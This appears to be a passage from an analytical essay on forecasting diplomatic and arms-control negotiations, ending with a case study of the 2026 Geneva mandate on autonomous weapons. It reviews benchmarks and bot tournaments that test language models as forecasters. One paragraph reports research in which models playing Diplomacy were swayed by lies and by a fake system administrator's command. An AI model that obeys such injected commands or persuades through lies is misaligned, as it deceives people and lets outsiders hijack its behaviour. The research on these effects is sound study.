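The last row concerns a proposed ban on producing fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons. In 2012, during the same session that scheduled the final arms trade conference, the General Assembly urged the Conference on Disarmament to begin negotiating the ban. Pakistan cast the only vote against the resolution, but it could block negotiations in the Conference, which works by consensus. According to the United Nations record of the vote, the resolution received more support than the arms trade resolution. The Assembly still left the subject with the Conference and created a group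 of experts that also had to work by consensus.

One likely reason is that supporters wanted Pakistan to stop producing fissile material, and a treaty without Pakistan could not make it stop. A landmine ban, by contrast, was worth having without Russia because it still bound more than a hundred other armies. NPT members face a problem closer to the one over fissile material. Potter and Bidgood point out that the NPT members' rules have allowed votes on substantive matters since 1975, but non-nuclear states want disarmament commitments from the nuclear powers, and outvoting those powers would not make them disarm.

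The arms trade talks were easier to forecast because their mandate gave supporters a way to put a blocked text to a vote. Paragraph 7 of the UN General Assembly's *The arms trade treaty* (2013) kept the subject on the Assembly's agenda and asked for a report as soon as possible after 28 March 2013. Oxfam explained in November 2012 that this would make a vote possible, and Woolcott later called it an "off-ramp" in his history *Arms Trade Treaty*. When the text was blocked, Kenya proposed sending it to a vote on behalf of 12 states, including the United States, which had helped to stop the conference eight months before.

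Without such a clause, timing is much harder to predict. Acheson and Fihn (2013) argued after the arms trade conference that states should avoid the consensus rule in future disarmament talks. The nuclear ban talks avoided it four years later, but campaigners make this argument after many failures, so it is weak evidence of when governments will act. A government's offer with a deadline is stronger evidence. Canada and Norway both made such offers, and states met the deadlines. But this rule is based on famous successes, and nobody seems to have counted the offers that failed.

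### Talk and fighting in the Korean armistice negotiations

All these cases rely on a few revealing statements. *Words of War*, a 2025 book on the Korean War, instead uses a complete transcript of the talks to measure when the two sides negotiated sincerely. The United Nations Command, fighting for South Korea, and the Communist side, North Korea and China, held 713 meetings between July 1951 and July 1953. Stenographers recorded 14,123 statements on 7,000 pages.

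The method is supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that a person has labelled:

1. The study divided long statements into segments of 300 words and counted how often each of 1,120 common terms appeared in each segment, mostly ignoring word order.
2. A person labelled 800 random segments, 400 from each side. A segment was sincere if it dealt only with the substance of the agenda, even to disagree. It was insincere if it contained hostility or obstinacy, such as accusations of lying.
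3. Several programs learned from most of these examples and then labelled the rest. The most accurate was a balanced random forest. This combines many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the word counts, and trains them on similar numbers of sincere and insincere examples.
4. That program labelled all the other segments, and the study combined the labels into one for each statement.

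Of 13,526 usable statements from the Korean War armistice talks, 61 percent were classified as sincere. The results fit the history of the talks, since 22 of the 24 most hostile days included discussion of prisoners of war, the issue that delayed the armistice longest. In formal plenary sessions, an average of 48 percent of the UN Command's statements and 36 percent of the Communists' were classified as sincere, compared with 61 and 59 percent in lower-level staff meetings. Forecasts based on public plenary debates may therefore rely on less sincere statements.

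The study then compared the talks with daily military reports. It measured casualties and movement of the front over the previous 60 days, giving recent days more weight. A UN Command statement in a plenary session had a 38 percent chance of being sincere when both measures were at their lowest, compared with 70 percent when both were at their highest. The Command negotiated more seriously after losing ground, and the Communists did so after losing soldiers, as measured by the number the Command had taken prisoner.

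However, the labels measure tone, not intention. In February 1952 the Communists nominated the Soviet Union as a neutral inspector of the armistice, although Soviet pilots were secretly fighting on their side. Such a proposal would count as sincere if it were worded politely. The program did detect the quarrel that followed, as the share of statements about neutral inspectors labeled insincere rose from 59 to 81 percent.

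The study also explains behaviour during the talks but does not forecast when they would end. Sincerity rose and fell instead of building steadily towards agreement, and talks resumed in April 1953 after Stalin's death and a change of American president. As with the climate speeches, the training examples came from the whole period, so the program was not predicting later meetings from earlier ones. Still, the link with fighting suggests that forecasters should follow events outside the talks. For the 2026 NPT conference, the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites was more informative than another year of speeches about disarmament.

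### Process tracing, interviews and expert judgement

Most analysis of arms control is qualitative. In process tracing, a researcher reconstructs a decision step by step and asks how likely each piece of evidence would be under rival explanations. A forecaster can do the same before the end. Suppose there was a 30 percent chance in early August 2022 that Russia would block the NPT document. Suppose also that a state planning to block demands outright deletion 90 percent of the time, and a state that will settle does so 30 percent of the time. After the Russian speech, the chance of a block becomes

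$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.3} \approx 0.56$$

These invented numbers show why the speech should have worried people even though it wasn't conclusive. Russia also didn't look for compromise wording, which would have raised the figure further. Mukhatzhanova identified both clues, but only after the conference.

Interviews can reveal what happened in private, as when diplomats anonymously told Flatoff and Kimball about the American and Iranian demands, but they are less useful as early warnings. Woolcott had better access than any interviewer and still had less than a day's notice of the block in 2013.

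Expert judgement is available earlier, but experts seldom express it in a form that can be scored. Two weeks before the 2013 conference, Arms Control Law's *The forthcoming UN Arms Trade Treaty Final Conference* (2013) called the prospects "positive but unpredictable", which fits any result. After the conference failed to reach consensus, Waltz and Smith wrote in *Arms Trade Treaty Consensus Blocked, But Success Only Delayed* that the treaty would "almost certainly" pass the General Assembly, a scorable forecast that proved right. Potter and Bidgood's warning about Iran was impressive, but they also listed Ukraine, the expiry of the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and a dispute over the UN's development goals as possible causes of failure. They thought the development goals might be the most disruptive wildcard, but Flatoff and Kimball's account of the collapse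 doesn't mention them as a cause. If Potter and Bidgood had given each danger a probability, readers could tell how much credit their forecast deserves.

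## How well do language models predict diplomatic outcomes?

A language model can assign a probability to every danger in a list like Potter and Bidgood's within minutes. Forecasters can give a model the documents and ask what will happen, or they can have copies of a model play the states in a negotiation and treat the result as the forecast. On ordinary questions about world events, the best AI systems now do about as well as the best human forecasters. Tests on diplomatic records are much narrower. Most start from an existing text, while treaty forecasters usually need to predict what the text will be.

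### Security Council votes

The most detailed test is UNBench, which Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science*, built from UN Security Council records for 1994 to 2024. The Council has 15 members. A resolution passes if at least nine vote for it and none of the five permanent members votes against. UNBench has four tasks:

1. Given a draft and one of its authors, the model picks the real co-sponsor from two to five candidates.
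2. Given a draft and a country, it predicts that country's vote.
3. Given a draft, it predicts whether the Council adopted it.
4. Given a draft and the votes, it writes the speech a country made afterwards.

Only the second and third tasks predict an outcome, and the third has a very strong baseline. The Council adopted 1,880 of the 1,978 drafts, so someone who always answered "adopted" would be right 95 percent of the time. Liang and colleagues therefore also report balanced accuracy, which averages the success rate on adopted drafts and the success rate on failed ones:

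| Method | Accuracy | Failed drafts identified | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "adopted" | 95% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 66% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97% | 45% | 72% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52% | 68% | 60% |

Judging by the published rates, the test set had about 1,000 drafts, 53 of which failed. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, identified 35 of the failures and wrongly predicted failure for 14 drafts that passed. These predictions are useful, although they are only two percentage points more accurate than predicting that every draft will pass.

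Single votes were harder to predict. About 98 percent of the 17,430 votes were in favour, and GPT-4o got 92 percent right, so always predicting a yes would have been more accurate. Its balanced accuracy across the three possible votes was 68 percent, compared with 33 percent for always predicting a yes. (The paper's summary table appears to swap the scores for votes and adoption, but the detailed tables are consistent.) The reported precision implies that when GPT-4o predicted an abstention or a vote against, it was right only about one time in ten. A forecaster using it to look for vetoes would have had many false alarms. The data contain only 16 votes against, and so at most 16 vetoes.

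GPT-4o is now several generations old, so its scores are mainly of historical interest, but the baseline problem remains for any model. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) avoids this problem by using only drafts that failed. The model votes as one of the five permanent members, and the test compares its vote with the real one. Predicting "in favour" when the country voted against scores +1, the opposite mistake scores −1, and mistakes involving an abstention score +0.5 or −0.5. A positive total means the model overstates the country's support.

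This design measures bias, so a model that makes one mistake in each direction scores zero, the same as a perfect model. Measuring accuracy would require ignoring the direction of each error. The test would also have to include some drafts that succeeded, because a real forecaster doesn't know in advance which drafts will fail.

### Leakage

GPT-4o's training data ends in October 2023 and may include news reports of Security Council votes held before then. On those votes, the model could be reproducing the result rather than predicting it. Researchers call this leakage, and it can make a poor forecaster look excellent. If a model reproduces 40 percent of the answers perfectly and has a Brier score of 0.20 on the rest, its overall score is 0.12, but it will score 0.20 on next year's questions because their answers are not in its training data.

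Liang and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o was relying on memory by splitting the test at its training cutoff. Balanced accuracy on single votes fell from 68 percent before the cutoff to 53 percent after it, which is consistent with memory having helped, though the later votes may also have been harder. On adoption, the scores were 82 percent before and 83 percent after. In another experiment, adding the date of each draft raised the share of failures GPT-4o identified from 66 to 81 percent. The date may have helped by supplying political context or by making the event easier to recall, and the experiment can't separate the two.

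*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites research showing that telling a model to "pretend not to know" an outcome does not reliably make it respond as if it didn't know.

Search engines are another source of leaks. A forecaster who tests a model on last year's conference may restrict its searches to articles from before the conference, but Google sometimes gives pages the wrong date, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses. In one test it covers, leaks affected 1.65 percent of search results. If leaks were spread at random, a system that reads 20 results per question would meet at least one on about 28 percent of questions (1 − 0.9835²⁰). Some leaks would not reveal the answer, but the tested system's Brier score was only slightly better than that of the best human forecasters (0.108 against 0.111, where lower is better), so a few leaks could have produced its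 lead.

The safest way to test a model is to have it forecast events that have not happened yet. Researchers should settle on the model, the instructions and the documents, then publish dated forecasts before the outcome is known. Publishing first also prevents researchers from using the outcome to choose their method. Someone who tries 20 versions of the instructions on a finished conference and reports the best one has done this, even if the model knew nothing about the outcome.

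### Trade disputes with the names removed

Unlike votes, most negotiations continue over many meetings. *TRADEVERSE* (Banerjee and Dasgupta, 2026) builds a test from 1,170 disputes between 1995 and 2026 in World Trade Organization (WTO) committees, where governments complain about one another's tariffs and regulations. The average dispute came up at about six meetings, and one came up at 52.

In one example, China complained in April 2023 about Türkiye's extra tariffs on electric cars. Türkiye at first only thanked China for its interest, but by October it was defending the tariffs as protection for an infant industry. Given such a record, the models had to name the product categories in dispute, identify the responding country after its name had been removed, and write that country's statement for the last meeting.

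The test covered six models, including several from 2026. They tended to list too many products. They identified the right country 81 to 93 percent of the time even when every country's name was hidden, but they were less accurate for non-Western countries (Banerjee and Dasgupta count Japan as Western). The gap ranged from 6.5 percentage points for GLM-5.2, the best model, to almost 17 for GPT-OSS-120B, which identified 92 percent of Western respondents and 75 percent of the others. The gap was still 5 to 12 points when the researchers excluded the European Union, the most frequent respondent.

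Banerjee and Dasgupta suggest that the models may have seen more text about Western countries, but leave the question to later research. If they are right, this imbalance is a serious weakness when forecasting negotiations that require consensus, because one government that the models understand poorly can decide the result. The three states that blocked the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 were all outside the Western group.

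The high accuracy is also weaker evidence of forecasting ability than it seems, because the models may be recognising arguments a government has already made rather than predicting new ones. Banerjee and Dasgupta conclude that the models work from the substance of each dispute, since hiding the other countries' names made almost no difference. But removing names doesn't stop a model recognising a dispute from its training data, because other details can identify the countries. For example, news coverage would link a presidential decree adding a 40 percent tariff on electric cars to Türkiye.

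Writing the last statement is closer to forecasting. The models wrote fluent, suitably diplomatic versions that contained few of the country's specific points. Five of the six did better with the whole history than with the last meeting alone, which is a reason to give a model the full record. The gain was small, four to five points out of 100 for GLM-5.2 on a measure of similarity in meaning. Repeating the country's previous statement would be the obvious baseline, and it may be hard to beat in a dispute that has lasted ten years. None of the three tasks involves predicting whether the government eventually changed its tariff or regulation.

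### Forecasting tournaments against people

Better evidence on forecasting itself comes from tournaments about events that are still in the future. Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, runs one for bots, which are programs that combine language models with news searches. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same ones. The organisers hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. They then compared the combined forecast of the ten best bots, chosen by their results on the other questions, with that of the professionals. Zero means the two teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals did better:

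| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The last two gaps are not statistically significant. The summer results come from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), which also reports that four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won the platform's seasonal cup for the first time.

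Combining forecasts helped only up to a point. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.1. Someone forecasting a treaty should therefore average a few systems with good records rather than every available model.

ForecastBench, another continuing test, compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with answers to newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving systems with a fixed human record. Good Judgment, the superforecasters' own company, has an interest in the answer, but the institute itself says that the adjustment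 becomes less reliable over time. The Metaculus tournaments avoid this problem because people and bots answer the same new questions, and their results also point to a near-tie.

Prediction markets set a harder standard. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from them and gives entrants the current market price. In *The copier line* (2026), Dominus calculated how well someone would have done by copying that price. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse, and none, including the superforecasters, did better by a convincing margin. If a negotiation has a liquid market, the market price is therefore the first forecast to consult. Few negotiations do, as the idle markets before Copenhagen showed. A cheap and competent AI forecast would be most useful for negotiations without a liquid market.

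These results may not carry over to treaty talks. Typical Metaculus questions asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter or whether OpenAI would file to go public by March, and all had answers within months. In the spring, the bots beat the professionals on numerical questions but did worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, which are the usual forms for questions about a treaty. The samples were small, however. In its standard instructions, Metaculus also tells its own bots to give extra weight to the status quo. That is good advice for most questions and for most weeks of a negotiation, but it does not help to predict when a deadlock will break.

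Negotiators also need conditional forecasts, such as whether Russia will accept the rest of a text if the chair deletes one paragraph. These are the closest thing to a direct question about a state's reservation point, the worst deal it would accept. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, but lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. Conditional forecasts are hard to score because only one of the conditions comes true. If the chair keeps the paragraph, nobody finds out what Russia would have done without it.

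### Models in the role of states

A simulation seems to offer a way around this, because the forecaster can run the talks with and without the paragraph. Each copy of the model gets a country's goals and the draft text, the copies exchange messages and proposals, and the program records whether they agree. The forecaster runs each version many times and counts the agreements.

If 80 of 100 runs end in agreement, the other 20 reflect chance differences in what the model wrote. A mistake in how the model represents Iran would be present in all 100, so the count is not a probability in the usual sense. The intervals from the Predictioneer's Game had the same weakness.

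Most research on negotiating models uses games. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had models play the board game Diplomacy, in which seven powers exchange public and private messages before moving their armies and fleets. Each tested model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model. Larger models generally did better. The score rewards survival, territory and an early victory, so it measures skill at the game, not how closely a model's play resembles a real government's behavior.

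Two of their other experiments raise concerns about forecasting this way. In the first, the researchers rewrote the instructions to encourage attacks. One model's share of orders that kept units in place fell from 59 to 24 percent, and another model won nine games out of ten as France, up from three. A simulated state's aggressiveness can therefore depend on a few sentences that the forecaster wrote. In the second, a model playing Turkey tried to win over six hostile powers. Lies and apologies worked better than reasoning or appeals to fairness. A fake system administrator's command, which would not make a real foreign ministry change sides, worked about as often as the best of these and improved relations by more than twice as much.

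*A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) is closer to treaty talks. Its games are modelled on COP30, the 2025 UN climate conference in Brazil, and consist of a series of deals between small groups. But the countries' goals come from position papers that people wrote for a role-playing exercise, so there is no real agreement to compare the results with. Neither study shows that simulated delegations reach the same agreements as real ones. A fair test would need a conference that has not yet met, because a rerun of the Paris conference, for example, would use models that have all been trained on the Paris Agreement.

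### Predicting the draft

In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) searched 79,954 papers, mostly by title and abstract, for tests of AI in foreign policy and found 12. Seven use games such as Diplomacy and Civilization, and the other five cover subjects such as wargames, escalation and territorial disputes. The count is probably a little low, because they omitted UNBench, which they cite elsewhere in the paper, and governments may have secret tests.

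Pozniak and Sania find four gaps in how language models are tested on diplomacy. The tests simplify diplomacy beyond recognition, and researchers lack shared public data, partly because governments keep the most useful records secret. The tests also ignore trust and personal relations, and they define success too differently for anyone to compare their results. Pozniak and Sania recommend testing small, well-defined tasks, such as mapping each actor's interests and constraints or flagging obligations in a draft, and comparing people alone, models alone and the two together. For a forecaster, mapping interests and constraints is close to coding positions and reservation points.

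For forecasting treaties, the most important distinction is whether the draft is finished or not yet written. By the time the Security Council votes, the sponsors have revised the text in closed consultations, so the draft given to a model already contains the concessions that made it acceptable. The data also leave out drafts that sponsors gave up on, just as a list of votes would leave out the NPT draft of 2026.

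Suppose a chair has a 50 percent chance of producing a text worth putting forward, and 95 percent of such texts pass. The chance of agreement is then 0.5 × 0.95, or about 48 percent. A model that predicted the final vote perfectly would remove very little of the uncertainty, because nearly all of it is about whether the chair will produce such a text.

Predictions of the draft are harder to test because the possible wordings are endless. Bracketed drafts help because they already list the competing options. Before a session, researchers could ask a model and a group of experts for the probability of each option, publish the answers, and compare both with the forecast that the latest unbracketed text will stay as it is. The list would need an extra option for wording that combines both sides, as in the cybercrime treaty. This would be a better test than asking a model to write the final text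 and measuring its similarity to the real one, which would reward fluent treaty language and could miss the difference between "shall" and "may".

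## Would the record have predicted the 2026 decision on autonomous weapons?

The Geneva conference of November 2026 ended in an argument over one bracketed sentence, the mandate for the next round of talks on autonomous weapons. Governments disagreed about its verb, the kind of document the talks should produce and whether to mention prohibitions. Most had made their views known well before the conference, so a forecaster had plenty of evidence. Testing the methods on this case now can show which ones fit the outcome, but not which one a forecaster would have trusted at the time.

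### Twelve years of talks

A lethal autonomous weapon can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) uses roughly this description, with the proviso that no part of the text has consensus until all of it does.

*Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025), a study for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, traces the history of these talks. In 2013 a UN investigator, Christof Heyns, urged each state to halt its own work on such weapons. CCW members responded by holding expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up the GGE. In 2018 its chair sorted the proposals into three kinds: a binding instrument, a non-binding one such as a political declaration, and a clarification of existing law. A year later the group adopted 11 principles, including that the law of armed conflict applies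 to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them, but it could not agree on which option to pursue.

In 2023, CCW members gave the group a mandate that left the question open. The group was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", and to do so "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025).

Meanwhile, supporters of a treaty took the subject to the UN General Assembly in New York, where no state has a veto. In 2023 Austria led a resolution asking the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, to collect governments' views. He published his report in July 2024 and called for a binding treaty by 2026. The treaty would ban weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with the law of armed conflict, and would regulate other autonomous weapons. The submissions gave forecasters a written record of governments' positions,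 but the 2026 deadline was Guterres's own goal, so they should not have read it as a summary of what states would accept.

In 2025, 156 states backed a further resolution, L.41, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). It asked CCW members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation", which was easy to vote for. Midway through the 2026 conference, the same campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. At least 58 of the 156 had therefore not gone that far, or had not said so in Geneva.

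### The September report

The GGE held its last session under the old mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The dispute over paragraph 36 had begun with the order of the words "control" and "judgment", but by then it was about how much control the law requires. One proposed amendment would have required people to remain able to act on their judgment as long as the weapon was operating. Singapore objected, according to the United Nations transcript, that an air-defence system may have only seconds to respond to an incoming threat, too little time for anyone to intervene. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, and not necessarily the weapon itself. Bangladesh worried that allowing "indirect" control would make human involvement "merely remote or procedural".

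The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript of its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, later addressing the review conference's preparatory committee. On 5 September, the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had reached consensus. But The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) noted that the text was not yet public, so outsiders could not see how the argument over paragraph 36 had ended.

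Three weeks later NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) relayed a Washington Post report that American and Russian negotiators had got several safeguards removed. The Post based its report on documents and three people familiar with the talks. States had therefore reached consensus partly by deleting what two governments disliked, and a forecaster who read the announcement of consensus as growing support for a treaty would have been too optimistic about November.

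### What governments wanted, and why

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it launch negotiations on rules for these weapons. The legal news service Jurist reported that most governments in the debate agreed that the existing laws of war were not written for automated targeting. Panama had told the GGE that without human control it would be hard to establish who was legally responsible for a war crime. Brazil's delegate said at the conference that the weapons were already in use and that the rules were late. The ICRC, which has no vote, considered the GGE's draft a sufficient basis for negotiating binding rules.

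The United States favoured voluntary norms and wanted more time. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting, mentions an American proposal to spend five years working out a mandate. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who had worked on earlier weapons treaties, dismissed the proposal, saying states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months. The United States had support on at least one point, as Britain and Canada had both spoken in September in favour of the American wording for the paragraph on which law applies.

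Russia argued that the law of armed conflict already covers autonomous weapons. According to Jurist, Russia cited its own 2024 working paper, which said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests.

Israel's reasons are clearest in the GGE transcript, where it objected to a reference to "applicable international law" because the phrase could bring in obligations from outside the law of armed conflict, such as human rights law. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) lists Israel with the United States and Russia as opponents of binding rules.

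China's position differed from that of the other large military powers. Bot Mutiny's summary lists it, with Iran, among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one, but doesn't give the terms. Coding the military powers as a single bloc would therefore have misclassified China. India is harder to code because the news accounts of the final week don't place it on either side, although Blanchard and Goussac's interviewees named it among the powers whose support any agreement would need. A dataset based on those accounts should leave India's position blank.

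Several American allies took positions in between. According to the same summary, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement, and European and NATO states were willing to support a protocol. Both could be true of the same government if it preferred a non-binding agreement but would accept a protocol.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The first sign of trouble came on 12 and 13 November, when two annual CCW meetings on mines and explosive remnants ended without adopting their agendas. Løvold (2026) explains in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks* that Russia would agree to the agendas only if observers spoke in a single slot at the end of the day, a slot any state could have stopped by complaining that a speech was political. Russia was targeting the European Union, which had used its speaking time to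 condemn the war in Ukraine. When the review conference opened on Monday 16 November, Russia blocked its agenda too.

Once the conference got to the mandate, its main proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. A clear majority backed this early in the week, and a dozen states wanted a one-year deadline instead. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed:

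| Time | Wording of the mandate |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" (all in brackets) |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate a "protocol"; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol"; then the same without the presumption |
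| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" at two in the morning, and both were gone from the text an hour and a half later. The conference finished shortly before five.

Løvold is not a neutral witness, because he works for Lex International, whose founder, Beatrice Fihn, complained that states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". But other reporting supports the main points of his account. A Reuters report in The Straits Times describes a draft from Friday that asked states to "progressively develop further rules", which matches his description of that afternoon's text. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) confirms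 the verb "elaborate" and the date of 2028. Jurist, citing the conference's draft final document, says that the GGE will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, after which states will decide whether it should be binding. Løvold is the only source for the order of the overnight drafts, because the meeting was closed.

Løvold's headline is more questionable because it blames the United States and Russia together. According to Bot Mutiny, diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering while the Americans were looking for a way to reach consensus. Both governments opposed a binding mandate, but Løvold's own account of the last hours describes only Russian objections, so Russia apparently set the limit on what could be agreed.

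### Whose words survived?

Five parts of the mandate give a rough incorporation rate for each side:

| Part | Treaty supporters | Alternative | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | Negotiate | Consider and formulate | Elaborate |
| Product | Protocol | Instrument or instruments | Instrument |
| Legal force | Binding | Voluntary | Undecided |
| Content | Prohibitions and restrictions | No mention | No mention |
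| Time allowed | Until 2028 | Five years | Until 2028 |

Treaty supporters got one of the five points, opponents got two, and the other two matched neither side's position. The opponents' win was larger than this count shows, because leaving the legal force undecided lets any of them block a binding protocol in 2028. Supporters won the date, which obliges the group to work on a text by then but does not oblige anyone to adopt one.

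The change from the 2023 mandate is small. The group will now draft an instrument instead of "elements" of one, still by consensus and still without knowing whether it will be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", but conceded that the glass could be half full or half empty. A forecaster who had predicted "no change" on legal force every year since 2018 would have been right every time.

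### Counting, averaging and looking for a veto

Suppose a forecaster had tried three methods on the weekend before the conference. The simplest is to count supporters. In September 2025, 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text. Stop Killer Robots (2026) put the number at over 70 by August 2026, including 66 of the CCW's 128 parties, a narrow majority of 52 percent. A forecaster relying on that count would have wrongly predicted a mandate to negotiate. Updating the count during the conference would have made the forecast worse, because the campaign's broader count had reached 98 states by the middle of the week and the text got weaker from then on.

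The weighted mean needs a scale. Løvold's sequence of drafts suggests one, although nobody could have drawn it beforehand in quite this form:

| Position | Mandate |
|---|---|
| 0 | Renew the mandate of 2023 |
| 25 | Elaborate an instrument, legal force undecided |
| 50 | Negotiate an instrument, legal force undecided |
| 75 | Negotiate an instrument that is presumably a protocol |
| 100 | Negotiate a binding protocol |

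The outcome was 25. Put the 66 parties at 100, the United States and Russia at 0, and leave out everyone whose position is unclear. If all 68 states count equally, the mean is 97, which is hopeless. If the two large powers each have an influence of 100 and the supporters 2 each, with salience equal, it drops to

$$\frac{66 \times 2 \times 100}{66 \times 2 + 2 \times 100} = \frac{13{,}200}{332} \approx 40$$

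An error of 15 points would be respectable by the standards of the EU and climate studies. But the influence scores are invented, and doubling the supporters' influence to 4 raises the forecast to 57. The positions are debatable too. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the 42 states had called the text a sufficient basis for "negotiations of an instrument", without specifying a protocol. Coding all 66 parties at 50 for that reason lowers the forecast from 40 to 20, which is almost exactly right. Someone who already knows the outcome can therefore choose influence scores and positions that produce it.

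If the supporters are at 100 and have an influence of 1 each, the United States and Russia would each have to count as much as 99 other states for the result to be exactly 25. That much weight is effectively a veto, so it makes more sense to model the veto directly.

The veto model's prediction depends on what Russia would accept. Russia had said that existing law was enough, which rules out a binding mandate. But it had accepted the 2023 mandate and had just let the GGE adopt its report, so it would probably accept some kind of further talks. It had also shown within the previous few days that it was willing to let a CCW meeting fail. The model therefore implies either a renewal of the old mandate, at 0, or no mandate, with renewal more likely.

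The forecast of 0 is right on the most important question, since states did not agree to negotiate a treaty. But it misses the outcome by 25 points, the same as guessing the middle of the scale. The model leaves out the leverage of treaty supporters, who could also refuse consent when the GGE's mandate was about to expire. If the talks in Geneva had lapsed, supporters could have taken the GGE's text to the General Assembly, where other states could outvote Russia and the United States. That probably explains why those two countries accepted slightly more than a simple renewal.

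The cruder veto forecast used for the arms-control cases, that states adopt nothing when one of them rejects what others insist on, is hard to apply here. It fits the conference's failure to adopt a binding mandate. But it would have wrongly predicted no mandate at all, since the majority did not insist on a binding one in the end.

| Method | Implied outcome | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Count of supporters | A mandate to negotiate | Wrong |
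| Weighted mean | 20 to 97, depending on the inputs | Anywhere from close to useless |
| Veto model | Old mandate renewed, or no mandate | Right that there would be no treaty mandate, too low on the wording |
| "No change" | Old mandate renewed | Much the same as the veto model |

A forecaster who treated the 52 percent of parties in favour as the probability of a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol would have a Brier score of 0.27, slightly worse than for always saying 50 percent. One who took Russia's position into account and said 5 percent would have scored 0.0025. But the "no change" baseline would also have pointed to a low probability, so this case can't show that the veto model adds much to it. Distinguishing the two would require a conference where a reluctant state gives way.

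### What people forecast at the time

Blanchard and Goussac's study, published 14 months before the decision, listed several forms that a renewed GGE mandate could take: an extension of the old one, a negotiating mandate, or broader or narrower terms of discussion. The actual mandate falls somewhere between the first two. The list was useful to diplomats, but it deserves little credit as a forecast because it covered nearly every outcome and gave no probabilities.

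Other statements in the study are easier to score. The authors expected a new General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2025 and a debate on a negotiating mandate at the review conference. Both happened. Their interviewees thought political tensions and the consensus rule made a binding instrument unlikely in the short term, and so far they have been right. Some expected it to take another decade. The interviewees also thought a process outside the UN was unlikely until states had tried every option inside it. It is too early to judge that prediction, though the new mandate gives cautious governments a reason to wait until 2028.

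The study was less successful in treating the end of 2026 as a likely turning point, though it was reporting what many participants believed and called the moment only a "possible" inflection point. States did have to decide something by then, but they decided to postpone the main question.

Two forecasts from the last weekend were more specific. Grete Herlofson, who heads the Norwegian Red Cross, said on 14 November that she would be "very surprised" if Russia and the United States agreed to any legal restrictions through the CCW. She was right, and if "very surprised" means a 10 percent chance, her Brier score is 0.01. Diplomatic sources told Løvold that Russia would object on Monday to letting observers speak, and Russia blocked the agenda that day. This was easy to predict after the two failed meetings of the previous week, but the public record supports such short-range forecasts well.

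Closer to the end of the talks, participants were less sure of the outcome. On Friday one diplomat told Reuters that positions were converging, and another called them "very, very entrenched". Both were partly right, since states agreed on a text only after removing the parts on which they were entrenched.

### Instructions, closed rooms and the majority's limit

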